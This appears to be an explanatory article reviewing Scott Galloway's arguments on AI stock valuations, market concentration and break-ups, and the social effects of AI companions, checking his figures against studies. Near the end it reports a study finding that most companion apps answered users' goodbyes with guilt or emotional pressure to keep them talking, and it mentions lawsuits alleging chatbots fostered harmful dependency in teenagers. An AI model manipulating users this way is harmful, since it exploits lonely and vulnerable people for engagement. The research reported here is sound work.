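# Scott Galloway on AI market concentration, AI companions and the social costs of AI

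## Galloway's background and his first positions on AI, 2023 to 2024

Scott Galloway (born 1964) is an American marketing professor, entrepreneur and commentator on technology companies. His faculty page at New York University's Stern School of Business lists him as an adjunct professor who teaches brand strategy and digital marketing to second-year MBA students. He has founded several companies, including the brand consultancy Prophet, the online gift shop RedEnvelope and the business-intelligence firm L2, which the research company Gartner bought for $155 million in 2017. He also writes the weekly newsletter *No Mercy / No Malice*, hosts his own *Prof G* podcasts and has co-hosted the podcast *Pivot* with the journalist Kara Swisher since 2018. In July 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed him to the University of California's board of regents, subject to confirmation by the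 State Senate.

Galloway's 2017 book *The Four* described how Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had grown so large and how their growth had harmed individuals and society. From that year he repeatedly called for the US government to break them up. He argued for this at length in *Esquire* in 2018, accusing the companies of avoiding taxes, destroying jobs and stifling young competitors. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that the case was "not strong".

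Galloway's complaint is about market concentration, the share of a market or stock index that its few largest companies hold. In AI, open-weight models work against concentration. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training), so a business that runs one need not buy access from the developer of a closed model, though it still needs the chips.

Galloway also has a commercial interest in AI. In 2019 he founded Section, a business training company, which raised $30 million two years later from investors led by the venture firm General Catalyst. In September 2023 Section announced 50 AI courses for the following twelve months and quoted Galloway's warning that companies not yet training their staff in AI were "falling behind". He advertises the courses in the same newsletter as his criticism. Galloway (2023), in *Techno-Narcissism*, attacked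 the vanity of AI executives, then added a postscript inviting readers to a workshop on generative AI strategy. Eleven months later Galloway (2024), in *Bubble.ai*, said AI stocks were in a bubble and ended with an advertisement for Section's AI Crash Course. By November 2026, according to Section's *We help workforces get value from AI*, the company was helping large employers deploy AI, and Galloway spoke regularly at its conferences. Section benefits when employers believe that AI matters and that their staff lag behind, so Galloway has a reason to rate the technology highly even while he attacks the companies that make it.

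His other long-running subject is the AI companion, a chatbot designed or used as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Replika, an early example, let subscribers exchange intimate messages and pictures with an artificial partner. More than half a million people had subscribed, according to the University of Sydney (2024), before the company temporarily switched off "erotic roleplay" in early 2023 for fear of regulators, a change users called "The Lobotomy". The maker of a companion app can alter or remove millions of companions at any time.

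### From cautious optimism to *Techno-Narcissism*

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientist Ian Bremmer interviewed Galloway for GZERO Media's *Why Scott Galloway is “cautiously optimistic” about AI* and asked him to place himself on a scale from panic to elation. Galloway chose a six or a seven. He reasoned that new technology causes pain at first but creates more jobs than it destroys over time. Three in five Americans once made their living from farming, and when machines removed nearly all of that work, other work took its place. He was more critical of OpenAI, whose founders had set it up to guard against the dangers of AI. He said it "smelled money" and converted to a for-profit. He also thought ChatGPT could become a major source of misinformation.

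At that point he expected a crowded market of chatbots with little to tell them apart. He thought Microsoft's search engine, Bing, might climb from 5 or 6% of searches to 20%, which would cost Google $100 billion to $500 billion in market value. Bremmer objected that Google's data and Microsoft's computing capacity would keep small companies out. Galloway agreed, and added that most of the value might go to whoever controlled the best data. Fifteen months later he listed Alphabet, Google's parent, among the winners of the boom.

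By June 2023 public debate had turned to warnings, from several of the people who had built AI, that it might destroy humanity. In his newsletter, Galloway attributed these warnings to ego and business strategy. He argued that an engineer who claims to have invented something that could end the world gets every reporter's attention and may also get protection from rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed to Congress a federal agency to scrutinise AI models and had offered to help define which companies should receive licences. Galloway read this as an established company asking the state to keep newcomers out, and he quoted the antitrust scholar Tim Wu, who thinks licensing kills competition in most places that adopt it. Galloway also suspected that founders who present the damage as an inevitable result of progress escape blame for it, as social media companies had done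 over teenage depression.

This account explains why an executive might exaggerate a danger, but it doesn't show whether the danger exists. It is also a poor fit for some of the people who gave the warning. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who wasn't selling a chatbot, signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in May 2023. In September of that year, Section named him as one of the experts for its monthly talks on AI. Galloway called AI sentience "a stretch" but saw "plausible paths to horrific outcomes", and by 2026 he accepted the extinction risk he had earlier dismissed.

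In 2023, Galloway worried about more immediate harms. An audit of one commercial résumé-screening system had found that it gave the most weight to the name Jared and to having played high school lacrosse. Amazon had abandoned its own screening tool because its scientists could not remove a bias toward men. Two lawyers had apologised to a federal judge for citations that ChatGPT had made up. Galloway also predicted a "disinformation apocalypse" before the 2024 US presidential election, in which Russia would flood the country with deepfakes of Joe Biden.

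He was less specific about what he wanted from government. He called for safety nets and new opportunities for workers whose jobs AI displaces. He also wanted international cooperation modelled on the treaties that limit nuclear and biological weapons, and on the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s for $300 million. He opposed a pause in AI development and called instead for "better business models … and more perp walks", the American custom of leading arrested suspects past the cameras. He did not name an offence or statute under which the executives should go to jail. The treaties are also an odd model for him, because they work through state control over who may hold a technology. A licensing agency, which he distrusted, would be one way to exercise that control at home.

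Galloway kept to the view on employment he had given Bremmer and supported it with figures from the Industrial Revolution. England had 7,900 hand spinners and weavers in 1760, the year he gives for Richard Arkwright's invention of spinning machinery, and 320,000 textile workers 27 years later. Readers commented beneath the essay that the count leaves out spinners and weavers in other countries, who lost their trade to English mills, and that factory hands earned far less than the craftsmen they replaced. He did not change his view that year, and in September 2023 he offered a free Section lecture, *The AI Optimist*, to explain why AI would create more jobs than it took.

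Five months later he gave more weight to the losses. In *Corporate Ozempic*, Galloway (2024) compared AI to the weight-loss drug that many people take and few admit to taking. Technology companies were announcing both layoffs and record profits, and he argued that this was because they were replacing staff with AI and avoiding saying so. Fortune (2024) brought the theory to a wider business audience. The theory is compatible with his optimism, since he had always said that the losses come first. It is hard to test, because it predicts that executives will be reluctant to admit cutting jobs because of AI, so their denials don't count against it. The companies might also have been cutting staff for other reasons, and telling the difference would require knowing which tasks software had taken over.

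### AI girlfriends and young men

In June 2023, Galloway's greatest fear about AI was that it would become "social media 2.0" and separate people further from one another. This worried him more than extinction or unemployment. He listed AI life coaches, friends and girlfriends among the products on their way, and in the same passage he disclosed that his own team was building an "AI Prof G".

That October, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he narrowed the worry to young men. *Young men need to learn "mating dynamics" in the AI age*, a post on the conservative commentary site Hot Air that draws on a New York Post report, recounts his warning about "AI sex bots" and heavy use of pornography. He wanted schools to teach "mating dynamics", the practical skills of courtship. He advised men to shower, exercise, put on a clean shirt, and ask a woman what she thinks. He described approaching women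 and making them feel safe as a skill, which implies that men who don't practice it may lose it or never learn it.

Hot Air's writer suggested how a chatbot might do the damage. CarynAI, a virtual girlfriend that men paid to talk to, would compliment a customer however he looked or behaved, so he had no reason to make an effort. It is just as plausible that men who already find dating hard turn to chatbots, which would make the chatbot a sign of their isolation rather than its cause. Lessons in courtship could help in either case, but restrictions on AI companions would do much less in the second.

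The subject came up again in November 2024 in Prof G Media's *The Risks and Opportunities of an AI Future* (2024), Galloway's conversation with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt gave the warning that made headlines. Hetzner (2024), in *Gen Z men could ditch real women for AI*, reports that Schmidt feared AI could soon offer an emotionally perfect girlfriend. Schmidt said people could become obsessed, especially those who are "not fully formed". He thought regulation would change only after some kind of calamity. According to TechSpot, Schmidt also wanted to amend Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so that companies would be liable in the worst cases.

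Galloway's own concern was the young men, and he had often voiced it before. In Hetzner's summary, Galloway said that young women were overtaking men at college and in earnings, that the #MeToo movement had, by design or by default, denigrated men, and that mothers were contacting him about sons who sat in the basement vaping and playing video games. Both news reports on the conversation also mention Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother had sued the company in October 2024, alleging that it had engineered a harmful dependency. Setzer's death was a real case to compare with Galloway's forecast, although Setzer was a child and Galloway had been talking mostly about men old enough to date.

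### The bubble and the case for break-ups

Galloway's warnings about the AI market took shape in the spring of 2024. He began his newsletter of 24 May with Nvidia, which then held 80% of the market for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The company had become the third most valuable in the world, and its sales to data centres had grown 427% in a year. Galloway had no doubt that AI stocks were in a bubble. He argued that the largest bubbles form when people speculate on a technology of real value, as they did with the internet in the 1990s, so AI could be both useful and overpriced.

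Galloway's central calculation covered Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Their combined market value had risen by $3 trillion during the AI boom, while forecasters expected generative AI to add $20 billion to their sales in 2024. Investors were paying $150 for each dollar of AI revenue. Before the boom they had paid about $10 per dollar of revenue for Microsoft, $5 for Alphabet and $4 for Amazon. Galloway estimated that the three companies would together need another $500 billion in annual revenue to justify the new valuation. The ratio of 150 exaggerates the problem, since it is calculated by attributing the entire rise in value to AI and dividing it by an early year's sales of a new product. The $500 billion is the better measure, because that much revenue would bring the ratio down to six, within the old range, and the estimate can be checked against later sales. For Nvidia he relied on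 Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU, who had calculated that investors were pricing in continued dominance in AI chips and similar dominance in a second market of the same size.

Galloway refused to date the crash, saying nobody can, but he described how it might start. In his scenario, a large company outside the technology industry, such as Walmart or Procter & Gamble, announces that AI has not earned the expected return and cuts its spending. Analysts ask every chief executive about AI returns on that week's earnings calls. Other companies cut back, prices slip, and speculators rush to sell. His precedent was Cisco, which made much of the equipment that the internet runs on. Investors in 1999 considered it the safe way to bet on the new technology. Its shares rose fortyfold between 1995 and 2000 and then fell with the rest. Galloway conceded that Nvidia, unlike Cisco, had spectacular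 earnings growth behind it as well as hype. One reader further objected that Cisco sold something close to a commodity, while few companies can design a high-end chip. Galloway advised investors to diversify and not to time the market, though he made market forecasts himself in 2025.

That same month he extended the complaint from chips to the companies that build AI models. In *It's frightening how concentrated this industry is*, an interview with the European technology site Tech.eu, he said that OpenAI should be called "Microsoft AI" because Microsoft controlled it, and that Anthropic and Perplexity had taken large investments from the same group of tech giants. "These companies need to be broken up," he said. He overstated Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Microsoft was its biggest backer and supplied its computing power, but had no vote on its board. Still, the AI companies did depend on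 a few investors, and Galloway no longer described the crowded contest he had predicted in February 2023.

Galloway argues that antitrust action helps competition by discouraging bundling, in which a company that dominates one market pushes its customers into using its product in another. He argued that Google would never have emerged if Microsoft had tied its search engine to Office, the software that most businesses already used. Microsoft held back because the US Department of Justice was watching. But an appeals court overturned the order to split Microsoft in 2001, so Google got its opening without a break-up. Galloway himself told Tech.eu that much of the value comes from scrutiny rather than break-ups. His example therefore supports vigorous enforcement more than it supports his demand that the companies be split.

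Galloway cited AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, as an example of a company that had been broken up. He said it became seven companies, each worth more than the original within about 11 years. He owned Amazon shares, he said, and hoped it would be broken up too, because he expected to make more money. But a break-up that enriches shareholders doesn't necessarily benefit customers. AT&T's regional successors kept their monopolies over local calls for years, and a monopoly can be worth a great deal. The interview also covered how hard it is for a government to break up a company with its headquarters abroad. Galloway thought Europe's best contribution was regulation, which he credited with making the rules easier for new entrants to understand.

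Galloway believed that competition would make products safer too. He had told GZERO Media that, with enough rivals, some social media company would eventually choose to bar users under 16 and check ages. But rivals might equally compete for the youngest users, as long as those users bring in revenue. Galloway was hopeful about AI on this point because its developers charged subscriptions. He thought subscriptions reward a company for useful answers, while advertising rewards it for holding attention. But Replika also charged a subscription, and a company that sells companionship by the month earns more the longer its customers stay attached.

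## Who profits from AI: his two forecasts of 2025

Galloway's two 2025 forecasts about who will profit from AI seem to contradict each other. In February he expected users to keep most of AI's value and shareholders in AI companies to get little. In October he described the US economy as a single bet on the shares of a few AI companies.

The February forecast followed a sudden fall in AI stocks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released an open-weight model almost as good as OpenAI's. It had reportedly spent $5 million on training, against $100 million for OpenAI. The $5 million covered only the final training run, not the research behind it. Investors still saw a threat to anyone selling expensive chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January.

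In *A New AI World*, Galloway (2025) concluded that perhaps no company would keep trillions of dollars of AI's value. He compared AI to vaccines, bicycles and air travel. A flight from London to New York takes seven hours and costs as little as $400, whereas his mother's steamship crossing sixty years earlier took seven days and cost four times as much. Passengers got most of the benefit, while airlines alternated between thin profits and huge losses. He had seen something similar on the board of Gateway, a large personal computer maker whose chief executive urged a sale because the company might run out of money.

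The computer example is ambiguous. Companies like Gateway earned little, but Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and the processor, grew very rich. Galloway's use of GPS is ambiguous in the same way, because he cites it both as a technology that produced trillion-dollar companies and as a public good. Users can gain a great deal from a technology while one or two of its suppliers make fortunes.

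In *How Does the End Begin?*, published in October, Galloway (2025) worried about what would happen if the fortunes failed to appear. He wrote that AI-related stocks had produced 75% of the return on the S&P 500, the main US share index, since ChatGPT's launch, and that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US economic growth that year. The 92% figure is much too high as a measure of what AI added to growth, because the US imports much of its AI hardware and imports don't count towards GDP. According to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force*, the research firm Morningstar estimated that AI investment contributed 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of 2025's 2% growth, or 20 to 30% of it.

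The two forecasts are compatible if AI is "a lousy business", as Galloway put it in February, and investors have priced its stocks as if it were a great one. When customers can easily switch to a nearly equal model, sellers have to cut prices, they earn less than investors expected and their shares fall. *The AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), from the Washington think tank CEPR, notes that shareholders are betting both on a record rise in productivity and on AI companies being its main beneficiaries. If Galloway was right in February, shareholders could lose money even if productivity rises as much as they expect.

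His view of the consequences changed. In February he told readers that a shift of value from shareholders to the public was nothing to fear, but in October he calculated that a collapse in share prices could cause a recession. He also suggested in October that AI might turn out "more like VR than GPS", meaning that it would be a disappointing product as well as a poor investment. The AI companies' revenue since then is strong evidence against that suggestion.

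### The October arithmetic

Galloway's calculations concern the Mag 10, his group of ten AI-linked stocks: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD, Broadcom and Palantir. He thought their share prices implied that AI would cut the companies' costs or raise their revenue by $1 trillion within two years. He argued that share prices would collapse if the companies fell short of that amount, and that white-collar jobs would disappear if they reached it.

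The crash scenario starts from the ten largest stocks in the S&P 500, which made up 40% of the index. If they lose half their value, the index loses 20%. These ten are not the same as the Mag 10, since they then included Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan Chase instead of AMD and Palantir. Confusing the two lists makes little difference, because Marcuard puts the eight largest stocks, all exposed to AI, at about 35% of the index, and halving those alone would cut it by 17 or 18%. A bigger assumption is that the other 490 stocks hold steady, when they could fall in a panic or rise as investors move their money.

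He then estimated that a 20% fall in the portfolios of the wealthy would reduce GDP by 2 to 3%. The richest tenth of Americans own 87% of the stocks and do half of the consumer spending. Consumer spending is about 68% of GDP, so they would have to cut their half, 34% of GDP, by roughly 6 to 9% to produce the fall he predicts. That is a larger cut than a common rule of thumb in economics implies, which is that households reduce their yearly spending by 3 to 5 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. American households owned roughly $50 trillion in stocks, so the richest tenth would lose about $8.7 trillion and spend $260 billion to $435 billion less. That is 0.9 to 1.4% of GDP, about half of his estimate. A crash would also stop much data centre construction, which he left out of his estimate, so the total damage could still approach his figure.

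For the other scenario, he divided $1 trillion by an average white-collar wage of $100,000 and got 10 million lost jobs. The US labour force is about 170 million, so unemployment would rise by about 6 percentage points. This result holds only if the whole trillion comes from wages, although he had just said that it could come from revenue. Meta, for example, has said that AI makes its advertisements 3 to 5% more effective, which raises revenue without layoffs. Cutting a job also saves the employer benefits and payroll taxes on top of the wage. At $130,000 per job, $1 trillion in savings would mean 7.7 million lost jobs.

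One omission, by contrast, could make the estimate of job losses too low. The Mag 10 employ about 2.5 million people, many in Amazon's warehouses, so most of the job cuts would have to happen at their customers, which would keep part of the savings. For the Mag 10 to collect $1 trillion this way, their customers would have to save more than that, and more than 10 million jobs might be lost.

Galloway presented the two outcomes as alternatives, but his own February argument implies that they could happen together. If cheap models let employers replace staff while competition keeps the sellers' profits low, workers and shareholders both lose.

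### Circular financing and "nowhere to hide"

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Galloway's example was Nvidia's planned investment of $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would get a stake in OpenAI and record the chips as sales. Investors who judge Nvidia by its sales might then bid up its shares, although Nvidia had funded part of the demand. OpenAI would receive working chips, so the deal could pay off if its own customers eventually spent enough. If they didn't, Nvidia would lose sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

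OpenAI had also promised Oracle $300 billion for data centres. Galloway pointed out that OpenAI didn't have the money and Oracle hadn't built the data centres. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, puts OpenAI's infrastructure commitments for 2025 at about $1 trillion, against annual revenue of roughly $20 billion.

In November 2025, Galloway said on the *Prof G Markets* podcast that OpenAI's collapse was the most likely trigger for a crash (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Scott Galloway warns of ‘nowhere to hide’ in markets*). He suspected that many of OpenAI's deals were "jazz hands", more show than substance, and noted that the share prices of Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Microsoft depended on them. Meta, Nvidia and Netflix had each once lost 50 to 70% of their value within a year. Galloway said "nobody gets out alive" if the ten largest companies fell that far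 together.

A year later OpenAI was growing, and the shock came from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 11 November 2026. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to Betz's *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). By 20 November the shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

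The AI sceptic Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Kress would probably rein in Nvidia's financing of its customers, and noted that Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61% since September 2025. That fall fits Galloway's suspicion of the deals. Yet investors could avoid the losses by holding other shares, at least at first. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) records that Nvidia lost 12.75% in the five trading days to 13 November, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose. But Galloway had in mind ten companies losing half their value, so one company's smaller fall is only a mild test of his forecast.

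### Three warning signs, applied to late 2026

Galloway took his warning signs from the analyst Azeem Azhar and the researcher Nathan Warren. Their essay, published that September in Exponential View (2025), compared AI with the railway, telecoms and dot-com bubbles and judged it a boom. Galloway chose three of their thresholds: AI capital spending above 2% of GDP, price-earnings ratios of 50 to 60, and internal cash covering less than 25% of capital spending.

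Whether spending has passed 2% of GDP depends on what one counts. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes ordinary office laptops, and the same categories averaged 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, so the boom has added about 1.2 percentage points.

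Company totals cover too much in a different way. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, but part of that goes abroad and part has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which only $51.1 billion was for its cloud division. Azhar and Warren assumed that 70% of the world's data-centre spending happens in the US. That share of the four companies' planned spending is about 1.6% of a $32 trillion economy. But Klein finds that these companies plus Oracle and SpaceX were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year by the third quarter, and 70% of that is 2.2% of the economy, so spending had roughly reached the threshold. Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that analysts expect the largest data-centre companies to spend about 3%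 of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029.

The price-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by its annual profit per share. In October 2025, Galloway gave a ratio of 35 for the Mag 10, based on the profits that analysts expected two years ahead. Azhar and Warren describe a ratio based on current profits, so 35 on his measure is not directly comparable with 50 on theirs. If profits grow by 20% a year, a price of 35 times the profits of two years ahead is about 50 times current profits.

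Later evidence is indirect. EconoFact reports that the Shiller ratio, which compares share prices with average profits over the past ten years, has come close to its dot-com peak. The ratio runs high whenever profits have grown quickly, as they have in this case. The fall in Nvidia's share price in November 2026 lowered the company's own ratio because its profits were still rising.

The cash threshold was still a long way off. In the latest twelve months, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count together covered their capital spending with their own cash and had $62.4 billion left over, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, however, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. S&P Global expects capital spending to consume all the operating cash of those four companies and Oracle from 2026 to 2028, though that cash would still cover close to 100% of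 the spending, according to *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. An S&P executive warned in October that the largest companies may carry more AI debt than they disclose, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

Azhar and Warren used five gauges, and in September 2025 they said that two in the red would mean a bubble. By November, according to Nolan (2025) in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, two red gauges meant caution and three meant a bubble. One was already red, because AI revenue covered only a sixth of the industry's investment. If that gauge has stayed red and the spending gauge has also turned red, they would indicate a bubble under the September rule but only caution under the November one. Azhar has since called the boom a stampede instead of a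 bubble.

Galloway left out the gauge most favourable to AI, revenue growth. Railway revenue was growing by 22% a year before the 1873 crash and telecoms revenue by 16% a year in the late 1990s, while AI revenue was doubling every year.

### Chips, cloud and models

Chipmakers have earned the most from the boom so far. Klein finds that the extra spending has gone mostly to six suppliers: Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue as profit, according to Xinhua. Nvidia's position resembles Intel's in the computer industry far more than Gateway's. Alphabet is a growing rival and now sells systems built on its own AI chips.

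Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and cheap models may not hurt them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues that the three companies will benefit if computing power stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because their costs will fall and customers will use more AI. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day that DeepSeek caused Nvidia's share price to plunge. The cloud companies have yet to earn back what they are spending, and they face new competition from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have begun to develop their own data centres.

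Galloway's February forecast was mainly about the models, and the evidence on them is mixed. Open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by about three months. Yet customers pay heavily for that lead. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, $11.6 billion in the next three months and $16.8 billion in the three after that. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of it reportedly an accounting charge.

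OpenAI has grown quickly too. In February 2025 Galloway mocked its proposed $300 billion valuation as 92 times its revenue, which implies revenue of about $3.3 billion. In November his co-host, Ed Elson, put its annual revenue at $13 billion, which would lower the ratio to 23 at the same valuation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, describes OpenAI's revenue as accelerating. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $100 billion a year by July 2026.

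AI models bring in a great deal of revenue, contrary to what Galloway expected, but it is less certain that they will bring lasting profit. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and Williams calculates that its annual revenue must also reach hundreds of billions to cover the cost.

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether competition in models will last. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns is mostly waste. *AI monopolies*, in Economic Policy, summarises Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's case for expecting extreme concentration in AI. Training the best models is very expensive, and websites increasingly block newcomers from collecting data that the large platforms already hold. Korinek and Vipra fear that one or two providers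 could control a significant part of the economy.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that only the company that gets there first bears the expense. Each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last, so a rival can get close to the leader for a fraction of the cost. They also think that having more users no longer gives a company a decisive advantage, because models now learn largely by practising on problems that engineers design. They sketch a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin margins, much as Galloway foresaw in February. Their argument covers only models, not chips or cloud computing, where the largest companies are strongest. It also depends on followers continuing to keep up. Many people in the industry believe that DeepSeek did so partly by training on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI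 has a strong incentive to prevent.

### Consumer apps and the courts

Galloway put ChatGPT's market share among consumer apps at 76% in October 2025 and argued that people were using it less for work. ChatGPT's strongest challengers already own the places where people spend time online. Google, for example, has built its Gemini model into its search engine.

A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search and search advertising. In September 2025 he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine and Gemini and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Another judge had found in April 2025 that Google also illegally monopolised parts of the market for advertising technology. In November 2025 Meta won the case in which the Federal Trade Commission sought to make it sell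 Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge held that the agency hadn't proved a current monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube.

Neither the search case nor the Meta case led to the break-ups Galloway had wanted since 2017. The search ruling is especially awkward for him because the judge was lenient partly on the ground that AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google.

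## AI companions and isolated young men: his case since October 2025

Galloway (2025) described in *Love Algorithmically* how he shut down an AI version of himself after six hours. A former teaching assistant, who by then worked at Google, had offered it as a way to answer the 20 to 30 requests for advice he receives each day. Google Labs trained the avatar on his podcasts, newsletters, books and public appearances, and neither side paid the other. The avatar had safeguards against giving mental health advice and against use by under-18s, and it sent anyone who mentioned self-harm to a crisis hotline. He still withdrew it because he feared that a young man might turn to it for companionship and then harm himself. One reader suggested instead that the avatar give dry answers, like a search engine, and cut users off after 20 questions or an hour a week.

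Galloway argues that people learn to handle conflict and form bonds through what he calls friction, which comes from dealing with others who judge them and tell them when they are wrong. An AI companion flatters its user, never complains and is always available, so someone who relies on one gets less of that practice. He calls the user's emotional tie to it a synthetic relationship. Companies earn more when users stay longer, so they profit from loneliness and have a reason to prolong it. A month earlier, in a newsletter on loneliness, Galloway (2025) had called men "especially vulnerable" and said they were choosing easy digital connections over difficult real ones.

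Galloway changed his mind about the avatar after hearing Kara Swisher interview the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death, which the company denies. Galloway also cited the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, which Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Another family has sued Character.AI over the death of a 13-year-old girl. All three were minors, and Raine used a general chatbot, not a companion app. Even if every allegation is true, a few deaths can't show how common the harm is or whom it mostly affects.

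### Effects on loneliness

The main studies of AI companions measure loneliness, well-being and time spent with other people. They do not measure the ability to handle conflict, so they test the friction argument only indirectly.

AI companions do comfort people in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Harvard researchers had participants talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness fell after each session, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower than in the control group. The participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. A controlled experiment like this can show causation, although the researchers counted only people who completed all seven days. A week is also too short to test Galloway's claim about people who rely on a companion for months or years.

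Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People assigned personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot.

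People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial and saw others less, which is the result closest to Galloway's worry. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, while Galloway gives a figure of more than 90 minutes for Character.AI's users.

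For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 adults who already used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. Those who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons. In the survey answers, heavier use in itself was associated with higher well-being, so time spent with a chatbot isn't a good measure of harm.

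Among people seeking companionship, the link with low well-being was stronger for those who used the chatbots most intensively and for those who disclosed the most about themselves. Both findings depend on classifying people by their stated main purpose, and only 11.8% of the sample, about 133 people, chose companionship. About half of all the users described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", and when the researchers classified people by those descriptions instead, neither finding was statistically significant.

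Stanford HAI's summary of the survey, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes too far when it says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, because a survey taken at one time can't show cause. The survey is more useful on whether chatbots can replace missing friends. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but the researchers found no sign that doing so made up for their lower well-being.

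In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up its survey of 1,182 users, reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) in the intensity of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. An increase of one standard deviation in time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a small loss of well-being through less time with people, roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

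That average could hide larger effects in the people Galloway worries about. Men and the most intensive users were less likely to return for the second survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence. The researchers also measured time with other people only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether chatbot use or isolation came first. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using the chatbots by then.

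Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier. A study of this kind can show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce or a lost job, could still cause both. The evidence is consistent with Galloway's fear of a vicious circle, but the effects measured so far are modest.

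### The profit motive

Galloway's best evidence about the companies comes from a Harvard study of how companion apps respond to a goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, and end each one with a farewell. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. (The paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 43%, which doesn't match the counts for each app.) The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this and was the only one that sold no premium extras. This fits Galloway's view that the business model is to blame, though it is a single example.

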